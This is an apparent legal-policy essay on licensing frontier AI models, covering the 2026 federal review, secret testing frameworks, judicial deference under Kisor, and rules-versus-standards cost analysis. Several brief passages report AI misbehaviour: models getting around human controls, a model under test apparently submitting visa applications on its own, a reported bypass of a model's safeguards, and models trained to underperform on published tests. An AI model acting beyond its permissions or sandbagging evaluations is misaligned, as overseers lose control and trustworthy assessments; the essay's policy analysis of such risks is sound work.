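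Wu has the better argument about the first months after a surprise. If a model shows that it can coach beginners through failed experiments, a letter to five companies will do more good that week than a proposed rule. But a sixth company would learn nothing from the letter, and the five recipients can't know whether the agency will care about the same thing next year. Cortez's expiration dates address most of Wu's worry about bad guesses, but not the two to four years it can take to make a rule. An agency might therefore reasonably start with a warning if it announced when a rule would replace it.

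Wu's argument also depends on a company being able to ignore the agency's warning, which would force the agency to make a rule or bring a case that a court can review. AI companies have been less able to do this than he assumed.

### The federal review since June 2026

In early May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The White House was also preparing an executive order. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that after industry complaints the administration shelved an earlier draft, which asked for 90 days of access before publication. Executive Order 14409 asks for up to 30 days.

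Under the order, a developer may ask the government whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model", give officials access, and help choose the trusted partners who will use the model first. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified process for measuring cyber capabilities. As printed in the Federal Register, the order does not extend that process to biology, so a model that taught beginners to grow viruses but was poor at hacking might never be covered. The order also gives nobody a right to sue the government for departing from its terms. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), called the arrangement voluntary in form but thought it created significant institutions for review before release.

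The White House finished its voluntary AI testing framework on August 3. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the starting date. A person familiar with the briefing told Fortune that only a handful of companies attended (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). The framework reportedly covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and present a national security risk, but the same person said nobody had clearly defined either term. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and no public version appears to have come out since.

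The review has still had real effects. De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages over two weeks, and that about 100 organizations have early access to covered models under unpublished selection criteria. She adds that the administration reportedly told CAISI, days after the June order, to stop publishing its model assessments.

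The strongest action against a developer came from outside the voluntary framework. According to a Cato Institute article, Anthropic says it had tested Fable 5 with government officials and received assurances that it was safe. The Commerce Department still imposed its June export restrictions, apparently after another private company reported a way around Fable's safeguards. The article describes the government's evidence as verbal. When Fable returned, it had new restrictions and passed requests to weaker models more often.

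Anthropic had little prospect of ordinary court review. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export-control decisions from the APA's provisions on rulemaking, adjudication and judicial review, including the arbitrary-and-capricious test. A company can still argue in court that an order violates the Constitution, and perhaps that it plainly exceeds the statute, but not that the department failed to consider the evidence or explain its decision. The department could therefore enforce an unpublished standard without first defending it, which an ordinary licensing agency could not do under *Pacific Gas*.

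### The case for and against secrecy

The administration wants to avoid what the June order calls "overly burdensome regulation" and to work with developers. The vice president made the same argument at the White House in September (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The government moved away from its earlier hands-off policy partly because advanced models had got around human controls, as the Arms Control Association explains in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. There is also good reason to classify the tests themselves, because a published set of hacking exercises would help attackers, and developers could train their models to do badly on it.

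These reasons do not justify keeping the threshold secret. De Mooy points out that export rules have long used published figures, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. She would publish the kinds of capability that trigger review, set a maximum wait before a developer may release its model, require written reasons and allow an appeal. An agency applying the sample criterion could likewise publish the ten-point limit and the type of volunteer, and withhold the laboratory procedure.

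The Cato article calls the system "a licensing system in disguise" and argues that companies which refuse the tests will probably face retaliation. The Anthropic episode is poor evidence for that prediction, because by the article's own account Anthropic had cooperated. It does show that cooperation and informal assurances did not protect the company, which may be worse for developers. Other critics think the review is too weak. JURIST, in *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, quotes Representative Don Beyer's complaint that companies can still release powerful models without "meaningful evaluation or review". Both criticisms can be right, because a developer that never volunteers may face no review, while one that does may still have its model shut off.

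Secrecy also favors companies already involved in the process. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and right wants the framework published, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's proposals for federal law, warns that a body that keeps updating its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable company it deals with. She argues that public consultation keeps such revisions from drifting toward what that company wants.

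If Congress created a real license, section 552 of the APA would generally bar the agency from using an unpublished general policy against someone who had no actual and timely notice of it. Properly classified material is exempt, so the hacking tests could stay secret. But the agency could not use an unclassified definition of "state-of-the-art" against a small developer that had never seen it, although it might be able to use it against a company that had attended the briefing.

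### The Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, President Trump and the heads of several companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a one-page accord that Trump called "morally binding". According to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026), companies are to monitor their models for dangers including biological and chemical threats, have an internal team check their controls, hire an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. An order issued the same day required federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI.

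In early October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force's first action resembled the warnings Wu described. After a State Department spokesman said an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications, the task force told AI companies to report and immediately correct any rogue behavior, according to Gold's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026). Its leaders added they would not tolerate late notice, "inadequate corrective action" or "a failure to take responsibility", according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

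A developer trying to obey would need to know what counts as "rogue" and how soon "immediately" is. The demand has no statute behind it, so it is not a binding rule, and missing an unstated deadline would not by itself break the law. After June, however, few companies would assume that the government had no other way to punish them.

The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, it also agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the President's science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Stan reports that the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, but that one of its vice chairs will build a system for companies to report incidents.

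Clayton may let the industry set up its own organization to write safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. He would know this model from chairing the SEC, which supervises a private body that regulates stockbrokers. That body's rules generally need SEC approval after public notice, but no statute provides for anything similar in AI.

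In a November 17 letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), senators urged the task force to bring companies and agencies together against AI-enabled cyberattacks. They wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, to write guidance, evaluation methods and standards for defensive AI tools. In July, the Congressional Research Service had suggested in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that Congress consider whether to require testing before release. The MONITOR Act would require such testing by turning the current practice into a formal license.

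As of early December 2026, there is no published federal threshold for biological help from a model. A developer whose model gave beginners a ten-point gain could volunteer for a review, but the review's benchmark measures hacking. If the developer had signed the accord, it would have a moral commitment to monitor the danger and might feel obliged to tell the task force. It could then release the model, but it would have no assurance that the Commerce Department would leave it on the market.

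## When courts accept an agency's reading of its own license rule

A licensing agency could avoid spending years on a precise regulation by putting a vague one through notice and comment and supplying the real criteria later, in letters and memoranda that interpret it. After *Perez*, it could revise those interpretations without inviting comments. Whether this works depends on how much weight judges give the interpretations. Judges once accepted almost any plausible one, but since 2019 the Supreme Court has required them to check several conditions first.

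### From wartime price controls to *Kisor*

The doctrine began with *Bowles v. Seminole Rock & Sand Co.* (1945), a dispute over a wartime price-control regulation. The Supreme Court wrote that when a regulation's meaning is in doubt, the agency's reading has "controlling weight unless it is plainly erroneous or inconsistent with the regulation". The Court cited no authority for this, and then found that the regulation's plain words supported the government anyway.

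In *Auer v. Robbins* (1997), police officers claimed overtime pay. Their claim depended on whether their salaries were "subject to" deductions for misconduct under Labor Department regulations. Their department's manual listed such deductions as a possible punishment, and the federal appeals courts had split four to two on whether that possibility alone made salaries "subject to" deductions. In a brief the Court had requested, the Labor Department argued that deductions had to be a realistic prospect, and the Court deferred to that reading. Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote the opinion, later called for the Court to reconsider this kind of deference.

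In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court considered when courts should defer to an agency's reading of its own regulation. James Kisor, a Vietnam veteran, wanted disability benefits backdated to 1982. The Department of Veterans Affairs refused because one of its administrative judges read the word "relevant" in a department regulation narrowly. The Federal Circuit thought both sides' readings were reasonable and deferred to the department's.

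The justices voted 5–4 to keep the doctrine, but all agreed that the Federal Circuit should look at Kisor's case again. Justice Elena Kagan, writing on this point for only four justices, argued that Congress would usually want the agency to resolve an unclear rule. The agency wrote the rule and may remember what it meant. It can also give one answer where courts might give several. Above all, she thought, the choice between two reasonable readings is usually a matter of policy. For example, deciding whether airport security limits on liquids and gels in carry-on bags cover a jar of truffle pâté requires knowing why gels are dangerous.

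Chief Justice John Roberts cast the fifth vote because he did not want to overrule precedent. He joined Kagan's account of the doctrine's limits, though not her defense of the doctrine, so her account of the limits binds lower courts.

### A staff letter about "adequate" safeguards

Suppose a statute contains the sample criterion, and the agency has issued a regulation under which safeguards are adequate if they "withstand determined efforts to get around them". Elm, an invented developer, trains a model and applies for a license to publish its weights. The head of the agency's testing office writes to Elm that "determined efforts" include retraining the downloaded model. Retraining removes Elm's safeguards in an afternoon, so the agency refuses the license, and Elm sues.

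*Kisor* requires the judges to first try to work out the regulation's meaning themselves, using all the usual tools of interpretation: its text, structure, history and purpose. Elm would argue that retraining a model removes its safeguards and does not "get around" them. Its argument would be stronger if another section listed the attacks that testers must try and all of them involved asking the model questions. But if the agency had assured a commenter during the rulemaking that the regulation would cover retrained models, the judges might find the meaning clear, and the agency would win without deference. The judges go on to the other conditions only if more than one reasonable reading remains. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who wanted to overrule *Auer*, predicted that courts would almost never get that far.

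The agency's reading must also be reasonable, so it must fall within the range of meanings the judges have found open. Kagan warned that this is "a requirement an agency can fail". A reading that covers retraining is probably reasonable. The agency could not reasonably require safeguards to survive every attack anyone might invent, because "determined" describes effort that has some limit.

Elm's strongest objection is probably that the letter is not the agency's official position. An interpretation need not come from the agency's head, and the Supreme Court has deferred to staff memoranda published in the *Federal Register*. But it must come from officials who are understood to make the agency's policy, in a form understood to state that policy. Kagan cited lower courts that had refused to defer to a mid-level official's speech and to a memo about a telephone call. A private letter from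 one office to one company looks more like these than like a published memorandum. She also cited a court that had refused to defer because the agency had said its own guides were not authoritative. This creates a problem for agencies, which use similar disclaimers to keep courts from treating guidance as a rule. The safest course is to state in the document that it binds nobody but gives the agency's official reading.

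The next condition is that the interpretation draw on the agency's expertise. The agency would easily satisfy it, because its testing office studies how quickly someone can strip a model's safeguards and how much skill that takes. Courts would not defer to the agency on a question that judges understand at least as well, such as who owns a model under ordinary property law or whether Elm can recover its lawyers' fees.

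Finally, the interpretation must reflect the agency's "fair and considered judgment". This rules out both an argument its lawyers devised to defend a past decision and a new reading that causes unfair surprise. In *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham Corp.* (2012), drug companies had for decades treated their sales representatives as exempt from overtime pay, and the Labor Department had not objected. Then the department argued in court briefs that the representatives were entitled to overtime pay. The Supreme Court refused to defer, because deference would have exposed the companies to heavy liability for this past practice.

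If the AI agency had licensed two models with published weights the year before without asking what happened after retraining, Elm could say that the letter replaced one reading with another. Kagan noted that the Court has rarely deferred in that situation. The agency would answer that the surprise is less serious than in *Christopher* because Elm is losing a license and does not owe back pay. The distinction is fair, but *Kisor* does not limit the bar on unfair surprise to fines and damages.

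The agency would probably get no deference. The dispute over "get around" might go either way, but the agency's letter fails on two other grounds: it was unpublished, and it arrived after training and contradicted two earlier licenses.

### Changing the facts

Now suppose the agency's head had signed the same interpretation and published it in the *Federal Register* a year before Elm began training, with the results of the agency's retraining experiments attached. Suppose also that the agency had not yet licensed any model with published weights. If the regulation's words were still open to both readings, the court should defer, even if the judges thought Elm's reading slightly better. Deference makes a difference in that situation because a court that already agrees with the agency has no need to defer to it.

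Even then, the agency's order should cite the regulation as the reason for refusing the license and use the interpretation only to explain the regulation. Kagan defended the doctrine partly by arguing that an interpretation never binds anyone by itself.

The result would reverse again if the regulation provided only that "safeguards must be adequate". In *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006), the US Attorney General had declared that a doctor who prescribed drugs for assisted suicide was not serving a "legitimate medical purpose", and he claimed deference because the phrase came from a federal regulation. The Supreme Court refused because the regulation did little more than repeat the statute, and an agency gains no special authority to interpret words it has merely copied or paraphrased from Congress.

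*Gonzales* limits how vague the agency's rule can be. Elm could argue that "withstand determined efforts to get around them" only restates "adequate". The agency could answer that the phrase at least makes the test about resistance to attack rather than, say, how quickly the developer responds to reported misuse. But the less a regulation adds to the statute, the weaker the agency's claim to deference.

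### What remains without deference

An agency that gets no deference can still persuade the court that its reading is right. In *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), employees wanted overtime for nights spent waiting to answer fire alarms, and a Labor Department official had published views on when waiting counts as work. The Supreme Court held that such views do not bind judges, but that judges should give them weight according to how thoroughly the agency considered the question, how sound its reasoning is, and whether it has been consistent.

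Under *Skidmore*, a short letter to Elm with no supporting evidence would count for little. The published version, with its experiments, might persuade a judge who has never seen anyone retrain a model. Roberts suggested in *Kisor* that the two approaches would usually lead to the same result, because much the same qualities earn an agency deference and make it persuasive. But in a close case, where a judge finds the agency's reading reasonable but thinks the developer's is better, the agency would win under *Kisor* and lose under *Skidmore*.

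Courts have had to use their own judgment in interpreting statutes since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended *Chevron* deference, although they may still give an agency's views respect under *Skidmore*. An agency therefore has a better claim to deference when it interprets its own phrase "determined efforts" than when it interprets Congress's word "adequate".

Under *Loper Bright*, a statute can still give an agency discretion, either by telling it to define a term or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable." The court then decides how far the agency's authority extends and whether the agency reasoned properly within it.

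If the licensing statute denied a license unless the safeguards were "adequate in the judgment of the Secretary", the Secretary could decide in Elm's case that the safeguards had to survive retraining. The court would ask whether that decision was reasonable and adequately explained, and would not have to decide whether it was the best reading of "adequate". The agency would therefore not need *Kisor*. If the statute said only "adequate", a court might treat the word as a grant of discretion, like "appropriate", or as an ordinary word for judges to interpret. Congress could avoid that dispute by adding "in the judgment of the Secretary".

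### How courts have applied *Kisor*

*Stare Decisis and the Missing Administrability Inquiry* (Hammond and Walker, 2025) provides the best evidence on how often courts defer to agencies. It covers nearly 1,000 decisions that cited *Kisor* in the five years after that ruling. In 466 of them, a court considered an agency's reading of a regulation. The courts deferred in 114 cases, about one in four. Agencies won 268, or 57.5 percent, so in most of their wins the court agreed with the agency without deferring. The win rate in the federal appeals courts was slightly higher, at 59.3 percent of 182 cases.

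Kavanaugh's prediction was largely right. Hammond and Walker classified 58.6 percent of the decisions as settled by whether the regulation was ambiguous. Courts that discussed this question found the regulation clear about two-thirds of the time. The agency won only about half of those cases, compared with 84 percent of the cases where the court found the regulation ambiguous. Elm's lawyers should therefore focus mainly on arguing that retraining clearly falls outside the regulation, even though the unofficial letter looks easier to attack.

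Courts have also been careless about the later conditions. Only 48 of the 114 decisions that deferred to the agency addressed all five conditions, perhaps in some cases because the parties did not dispute them. A few courts cited *Kisor* and then applied the old "plainly erroneous" test. An agency with a weak letter might therefore still win, but it would be unwise to rely on this.

In earlier studies, agencies won between 71 and 82 percent of cases in which courts invoked *Auer*. Hammond and Walker caution against using these figures to conclude that agencies lost many more cases because of *Kisor*. The studies counted different kinds of cases, and companies may challenge more interpretations once they think they can win.

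The appeals courts disagree on how much *Kisor* changed. In 2020 the First Circuit said that *Kisor* had reaffirmed and clarified *Auer*. A week later the Eighth Circuit said that *Kisor* had "all but overruled" *Auer*. The courts also haven't settled whether to defer when the government doesn't ask them to, though the First Circuit has indicated that the government must raise the point. In Kisor's case, the department gave up its claim to deference after the Supreme Court sent the case back. The Federal Circuit then held that "relevant" was not ambiguous after all, and Kisor lost again.

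Results vary widely between agencies. The Labor Department won 36 percent of its 59 cases, while the Social Security Administration won all 13 of its cases. An AI licensing agency might do better than the Labor Department, because its interpretations would more often depend on technical facts. In a 2020 case about renewable fuel, the D.C. Circuit deferred to the EPA's reading of a technical provision because that reading drew on the agency's expertise. Agencies won 13 of the 18 cases the study counted in that court, which would hear appeals over emergency orders under the July FRONTIER Act. But 18 cases are too few to predict much from.

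The study period ends on June 27, 2024, the day before the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright*, so the study cannot show whether judges have become more reluctant to defer to agencies on regulations since they stopped deferring on statutes.

### Will *Kisor* last?

*Kisor* was still good law in early December 2026, but its support on the Court is weak. Justice Neil Gorsuch called the 2019 decision "more a stay of execution than a pardon". Only four justices defended the doctrine on its merits, and two of them, Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Stephen Breyer, have since left the Court.

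*Loper Bright* gave opponents of this deference a new argument. The Court relied on section 706 of the APA, which directs judges to decide all relevant questions of law. The same sentence directs them to determine the meaning of an agency action, and a regulation is an agency action. Kagan argued in *Kisor* in 2019 that a judge can determine what a rule means by deferring to a reasonable reading of it. That is harder to maintain now that the Court has rejected much the same argument for statutes. But Roberts, who wrote *Loper Bright*, wrote in *Kisor* that deference on regulations and deference on statutes raise distinct issues.

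A pending case about criminal sentences may show what the current justices think. The US Sentencing Commission issues guidelines that judges must consider, along with commentary explaining them. One guideline recommends a longer sentence if a gun can take a "large capacity magazine", which the commentary defines as one that holds more than 15 rounds. The defendant, Kendrick Beaird, had a magazine that held 17.

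Under *Stinson v. United States* (1993), judges must follow the commentary unless it is inconsistent with the guideline. *SCOTUS to Decide Effect of Kisor on Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) reports that the appeals courts are divided on whether *Kisor* changed that. Some have reasoned that *Stinson* took its rule from *Seminole Rock*, so the limits *Kisor* placed on *Seminole Rock* should also apply to *Stinson*. Others have kept the old rule because *Kisor* concerned an executive agency and its majority never mentioned changing *Stinson*, as ArentFox Schiff's *Who Gets the Last Word?* explains. In its June brief, the United States (2026) argued that courts should read *Stinson* in light of *Kisor*, but that *Stinson* would still often require deference.

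The Supreme Court heard *Beaird v. United States* on October 13, 2026. Gorsuch warned that deferring to the commission would leave "a pretty big hole" in *Loper Bright*, according to Balls & Strikes' *Neil Seems Gorsuch Distressed That No One Wants To Overhaul Criminal Sentencing* (2026). Most of his colleagues seemed unconvinced. Justice Samuel Alito asked how judges could decide what "large capacity" means without some deference to "what is essentially a policy call". Law360's *Justices Wary Of Weakening Sentencing Commentary* reported that some justices also wondered whether thousands of prisoners would seek new sentences if Beaird won.

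Alito's question applies equally to an AI license, because nobody can tell from the words "determined efforts" whether a safeguard must hold for ten hours or a hundred. But a ruling for the commission might not help a licensing agency much. Roberts distinguished *Loper Bright* partly because the commission is in the judicial branch and gives non-binding advice, whereas an AI agency would probably be in the executive branch and its license rules would bind developers. A broad ruling for Beaird would be more informative, because it would suggest that the Court was ready to abandon *Kisor* as well. The Court had not announced a decision by early December.

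### Does deference encourage vague rules?

John Manning, a law professor, made the most influential argument against the doctrine in *Constitutional Structure and Judicial Deference to Agency Interpretations of Agency Rules* (1996). Congress has a reason to write precise statutes, because a vague one hands power to somebody else. But an agency that writes a vague regulation keeps the power to decide later what it means. If courts accept its later readings, the agency avoids the work of writing a precise rule and gives up little, while companies get less warning of what the law requires. Manning wanted courts to use *Skidmore*'s weaker standard instead. Scalia later adopted the argument, and Kisor's lawyers relied on it.

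Kagan and the three justices who joined her on this point replied that there was almost no evidence of agencies behaving this way. They quoted two scholars who knew of no regulation that an agency had made vague because of *Auer*. One of the two had reviewed thousands of rules while in government. The justices also thought agencies had stronger reasons to be clear. People comply more readily with a rule they understand, and companies often press for precise rules. An agency is more likely to lose in court over a vague rule, and a later administration can reinterpret it.

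Another law professor, Daniel Walters, tested Manning's prediction in *The Self-Delegation False Alarm* (2019). He collected the texts of federal rules from 1982 to 2016 and used linguistic measures to estimate how vague they were. If deference encouraged vagueness, rules should have become vaguer after *Auer* strengthened the doctrine in 1997. Walters found no measurable increase in vagueness, and by one measure rules became more specific.

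This is good evidence against a general shift toward vague rules, though it doesn't rule out the behavior Manning described. Courts had deferred to agencies under *Seminole Rock* for decades before 1997, so *Auer* may have changed the incentive too little to affect how agencies wrote. Linguistic measures can also miss a single word that an agency left vague on purpose. A fifty-page regulation on AI licenses could specify the number of volunteers, the length of the trial and the format of the report, and still leave "adequate" undefined. It would score as precise even though the agency had kept the most important decision for itself.

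*Kisor* weakens the incentive Manning identified, since an agency that leaves a term open can no longer count on a court to accept its later reading. An AI agency might still write a vague rule because it doesn't yet know how long a safeguard should hold or because its officials can't agree. The risk that a later administration will reinterpret such a rule has grown. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) describes how the Supreme Court, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided in June 2026, ended Congress's power to protect the heads of expert agencies from removal by the president. Officials who wrote "determined efforts" in 2027, intending it to cover retraining, could be gone by February 2029. Their successors could then announce, without amending the regulation, that the phrase meant only an hour of clever questions.

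## Combining the routes and comparing their costs

Agencies rarely set all their criteria in one way. They write regulations about what they already know, decide the rest one application at a time, and change the mix as they learn. An AI agency with ten applications a year has far less to gain from a detailed rule than a benefits office with a million claims. But a single wrong license could cause losses greater than all the agency will ever spend on procedure, so the number of applications isn't enough to decide whether a detailed rule is worth writing.

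### Arguments for firmer standards

Judge Henry Friendly made the classic argument for firmer standards in a 1962 lecture at Harvard. Friendly, who had practiced law for thirty years, partly as general counsel of Pan American World Airways, complained that agencies decided case after case without developing standards definite enough for anyone to predict the next result. He did not insist that the standards come from regulations. Judge Randolph (1999), in *Administrative Law and the Legacy of Henry J. Friendly*, quotes his advice that judges should state a principle that fits everyone with a similar problem, and overrule it openly if it isn't working. The advice would suit an official writing license orders just as well.

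Friendly made an exception for contests between applicants for a single broadcast license. Randolph recalls that Friendly thought rational standards might be impossible in those contests and that an auction might be better. The FCC's defeat in *Bechtel* supported his view. An auction would not help an AI agency, because any number of models can be safe, and the highest bidder's model may not be.

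Kenneth Culp Davis, a leading scholar of administrative law, wanted agencies to make rules much earlier. In *Discretionary Justice* (1969), he answered the usual objection, that a new agency knows too little to generalize, by arguing that a rule can simply describe a hypothetical case and state how the agency would decide it. An AI agency could follow his advice by putting three invented applications, like those of Alder, Birch and Cedar, through notice and comment before any real company applied. Biosecurity researchers, who have no right to be heard in Alder's own case, could then point out that average scores are a bad measure.

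David Shapiro, in a 1965 *Harvard Law Review* article, also saw large advantages in rules, which let everyone affected take part and usually apply only to the future. But he explained that officials often prefer to decide case by case because an agency must follow its own regulation until it amends it, while it can avoid following an earlier decision by finding some difference between the applicants. Since *Fox*, an agency that departs from an earlier order must at least acknowledge that it is doing so, but it still doesn't need the two years and round of public comments that amending a rule can take.

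### How precise a criterion should be

Vague and precise rules both have drawbacks. In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), the law professor Colin Diver distinguished three qualities people want from a rule. A rule is transparent if its words have settled meanings, accessible if people can apply it without much effort, and congruent if its results match its purpose.

His example was the retirement of airline pilots. A ban on flying after a sixtieth birthday is transparent, but it grounds healthy pilots. A ban on pilots who pose "an unreasonable risk of an accident" seems to fit the purpose better, but officials will disagree about whom it covers. A long table combining age, eyesight, blood pressure and flying hours might sort pilots accurately, but it would be hard to use. The ten-point limit in the sample criterion is like the age limit, and a requirement for "adequate"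 safeguards is like the ban on "unreasonable risk". An agency could also write the equivalent of the table, with a separate limit for every type of user, task and method of release.

Diver noticed that agencies tend to write vaguer standards for licenses than for prohibitions, and he thought this was often sensible. During the 1970s the Comptroller of the Currency, who charters national banks, received only about 120 formal applications a year. The Comptroller published lists of factors, such as the bank's management and the community's needs, without saying how much each counted. The staff of a Senate committee complained that this exposed him to charges of favoritism. Diver defended the vagueness because the decisions were few and complicated, and because he thought the standards served to select applicants rather than to change anyone's behavior.

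An AI agency would make even fewer decisions, but his point about behavior doesn't apply to AI developers. Bank founders can do little about their town's population, whereas a developer can remove virology papers from its training data, build stronger filters or restrict who gets access. The developer is more likely to take these steps in time if it knows what the agency will measure. The Administrative Conference of the United States, for which Diver did part of this work, has said that it generally favors precision.

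### A formula for when a rule pays

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) gives the economic version of this argument. It defines a rule as a law whose content the government supplies before people act, and a standard as one whose content the government supplies afterward. These are not the APA's definitions. In Kaplow's sense, a license order that explains why ten points is too much works partly as a rule for the next developer.

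A rule costs more to create, because somebody must work out its content in advance. A standard costs more to use, because each applicant has to guess what it means and each official has to work it out again. The more often the question comes up, the better a rule looks. With an allowance for the poor fit that worried Diver, a rule pays when

R < N × S − F

where R is the extra one-time cost of making the rule, N is the number of decisions under it, S is the saving in each decision, and F is the total cost of poor fit. Kaplow himself treated fit as a separate question, because a rule can be as complicated as any standard. But an agency that has run only a few trials can't write a complicated rule that fits well, so for a new AI license the two questions are hard to separate.

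If the cost of poor fit recurs in every decision, F = N × f, where f is the cost per decision, and the test becomes R < N × (S − f). When f is larger than S, the rule costs more than it saves on every decision, so it fails the test however large N is.

Time also limits N. If a criterion stays appropriate for L months from the day the agency starts work on it, and takes D months to make, the agency can use it for only L − D months.

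At least five companies took part in federal reviews of new models in 2026 or agreed to do so: Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. If each submitted two models a year, the agency would decide ten applications a year. Two is probably low, since Anthropic was already offering Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by June. The count would rise further if major updates needed separate licenses.

The remaining figures are illustrative. Making the ten-point rule costs $20 million more than leaving the question open, mostly for extra trials. The rule saves $1 million per decision in experts, lawyers and staff time, but poor fit costs $200,000 per decision, so the net saving is $800,000. The rule takes 30 months to make, which is within the usual range for a major rule, and stays apt until 48 months after work on it begins. It is therefore useful for 18 months and covers 15 decisions. It saves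 $12 million in total, which is $8 million less than the added cost of making it. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Useful months | Decisions | Net gain from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 15 | −$8 million |
| The rule takes 12 months to make | 36 | 30 | +$4 million |
| The limit stays apt for 72 months | 42 | 35 | +$8 million |
| The limit stays apt for 30 months | 0 | 0 | −$20 million |
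| Each company submits four models a year | 18 | 30 | +$4 million |
| Poor fit costs $1.2 million per decision | 18 | 15 | −$23 million |

Halving the time or doubling the number of models is enough to reverse the answer, and so is counting the cost of delay. A developer that expects to earn $100 million a month gains about $25 million in sales if a clear rule gets it a decision one week sooner. Most of that gain probably doesn't benefit society, because customers would have used another model in the meantime. But if only a tenth of it benefits society, the rule comes out almost $30 million ahead.

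The result is most sensitive to the risk of a disaster. Suppose a wrongly licensed model contributes to an attack that does $10 billion of damage. If the ten-point rule raises the chance of this by one in ten thousand per license, because dangerous models fall under the limit, it adds $1 million in expected cost per decision and cancels the whole saving. If the rule lowers the chance by the same amount, because it stops a tired or pressured official from approving a bad model, it gains $7 million overall. Diver described this as exchanging errors of misapplication for errors of misspecification. Nobody can measure a difference of one in ten thousand, so an AI agency can't use the formula to decide whether to make the rule, but the formula does show that administrative savings are a weak reason either way.

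The timing calculation is more useful because it gives different results for different parts of the sample criterion. A definition of "untrained person" might serve for ten years, which would leave 90 months of use after the rule takes effect. A requirement that safeguards survive a hundred hours of attack might be out of date in two years, six months before the rule was ready. Whatever the rule says, about 25 applications would arrive during the 30 months it took to make, compared with 15 afterward, so the agency needs some way to decide applications before the rule is ready.

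### A broad rule with decisions under it

The most common combination is a regulation that settles the issues common to all applicants and leaves the rest to license orders. For the sample criterion, the regulation could define an untrained person, fix the baseline, and list the kinds of attack that safeguards must resist. Officials would decide in each order whether a particular company's safeguards were adequate. An appendix could use Davis's worked examples to show how the parts fit together without committing the agency to a number for every case.

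The drafters must decide whether passing the published tests guarantees a license or is only a requirement for one. A guarantee gives developers certainty but may force the agency to license a model with an unforeseen danger. Without a guarantee, a developer could pass every test and still be refused. A middle course is to guarantee the license unless the agency finds, on evidence specific to the model, a serious danger that the tests didn't measure.

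Officials would also have to use the discretion the regulation leaves them. If they refused a dozen applications because the safeguards failed a test that was not in the regulation, a court could object as the Fifth Circuit did in the e-cigarette cases. Once the agency has decided several applications for the same reason, it should start amending the regulation to include that reason.

### Waivers and special conditions

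A waiver lets an agency keep a firm rule but excuse an applicant whose case falls outside the rule's purpose. In *WAIT Radio v. FCC* (1969), a Chicago station licensed to broadcast only by day asked to broadcast at night, on a frequency that FCC rules reserved at night for a distant high-powered station. It proposed an antenna that would limit interference. The FCC refused with little explanation, and the D.C. Circuit sent the case back without ordering the FCC to grant the waiver. In a passage that Diver quotes, the court wrote that adhering inflexibly to regulations "without any procedure for waiver poses legal difficulties". It also warned that anyone seeking a waiver "faces a high hurdle even at the starting gate", and in 1972 it upheld the FCC's second refusal.

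Other agencies have been much stricter. According to Diver, by 1983 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had denied without a hearing every pilot's petition for exemption from the age-60 rule, and the appeals courts had upheld it each time. He adds that the Supreme Court has declined to require waivers universally. An AI agency would still be wise to offer them, since the Court in *Storer* let the FCC skip a hearing partly because applicants could argue for an exception.

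Waivers also reduce the amount of work a rule saves. If all ten applicants ask to be excused from the ten-point limit, the agency will argue about material help ten times a year, just as it would without a limit. The agency can discourage such requests by requiring each developer to identify what is different about its model, and by publishing its reasons when it grants a waiver. For example, a developer whose model had a twelve-point gain could point out that the model was available only to twenty vetted laboratories.

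A waiver can correct a rule only where it is too harsh, because developers won't ask the agency for a stricter one. The FAA can address the opposite problem, a rule that is too lax, by issuing "special conditions" when a new aircraft has a novel or unusual feature that the regulations don't adequately cover. These conditions aim at the level of safety the regulations provide for ordinary designs. Each set is a regulation that applies to one product, and it fits the APA's definition of a rule, which covers statements of "particular applicability". The FAA normally invites comments, but it often skips this step if it has already taken comments on much the same conditions for an earlier aircraft.

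Even when a regulator writes conditions for an individual case, much depends on the people who check compliance, as the Boeing 787 shows. The FAA's battery rules predated large lithium-ion batteries, so in 2007 the agency issued special conditions for the 787. These required, among other things, a design that would prevent uncontrolled rises in temperature. In January 2013 the batteries on two 787s overheated within ten days of each other, and the FAA grounded the US fleet. The special conditions had covered this danger, but the National Transportation Safety Board later found that Boeing had not designed for the worst effects of a short circuit inside a cell, and that the FAA had missed this during certification.

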